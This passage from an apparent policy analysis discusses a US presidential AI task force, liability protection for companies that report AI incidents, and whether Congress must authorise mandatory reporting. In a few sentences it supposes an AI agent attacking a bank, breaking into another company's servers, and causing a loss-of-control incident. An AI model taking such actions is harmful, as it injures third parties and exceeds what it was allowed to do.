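Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. This is a problem for the Force, which asks companies to confess while its vice chairman runs one of the agencies that might sue them. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to tell Michael as little as possible until they know what he will pass on to Ferguson.

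The Force seems to have recognised this by its meeting on 12 November, when its members discussed protecting those who report. The two accounts differ on who would benefit. Channel NewsAsia describes protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that reveal weaknesses or attacks. Shorouk News reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones.

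A bank that an AI agent has attacked is a victim, and protecting it from punishment does the public little harm. But a developer whose agent carried out the attack is partly responsible, and if it expects leniency it has less reason to prevent the next one. One solution would be to protect a developer only if it reports promptly and fixes the problem. Federal agencies can promise leniency, but they cannot stop injured companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges. Callahan's safe harbours had run into the same limit two years earlier.

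The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that voluntarily share information about digital threats, was also close to lapsing. Congress had passed a short extension in September, but the act would expire in early December unless Congress acted again. By mid-November the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

### The argument over authorisation

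Kupor gave the administration's main reason for avoiding fixed rules. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and base regulations on it that later have unintended consequences. This is a strong argument against writing a computing threshold or a particular test into law, but a weak one against requiring companies to report incidents. A company can report that its agent broke into another company's servers even if no one predicted how AI would develop.

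Kupor and other officials also think that securities law will make outside audits and reports to company boards an effective check on developers, because a company that misleads its investors about safety can face severe consequences. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, so the argument has practical relevance. But securities law protects investors, and a loss-of-control incident that harms other people but doesn't affect the company's value might never concern them.

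Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had helped draft the Great American AI Act, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public-relations exercise. Like Biden's AI Council, the Force has no power of its own over companies and may not outlast the president who set it up, though Trahan's objection does not mean that Trump had no right to create it.

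Trahan has her own bill to promote, but the dispute over the visa applications supports her point. The Force could demand reports within five days of its announcement, much faster than Congress could have passed a law, but it could not say what would happen to a company that refused.

The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if counted, as Gold reports, from the day the group adopted its charter. In its account of the first meeting, the White House described the group itself as established for 120 days, so the Force may expire when it delivers its report. Its recommendations will reach Trump about a month after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. He can carry out any that rest on existing powers, but he will need Democratic votes to create a legal duty to report.
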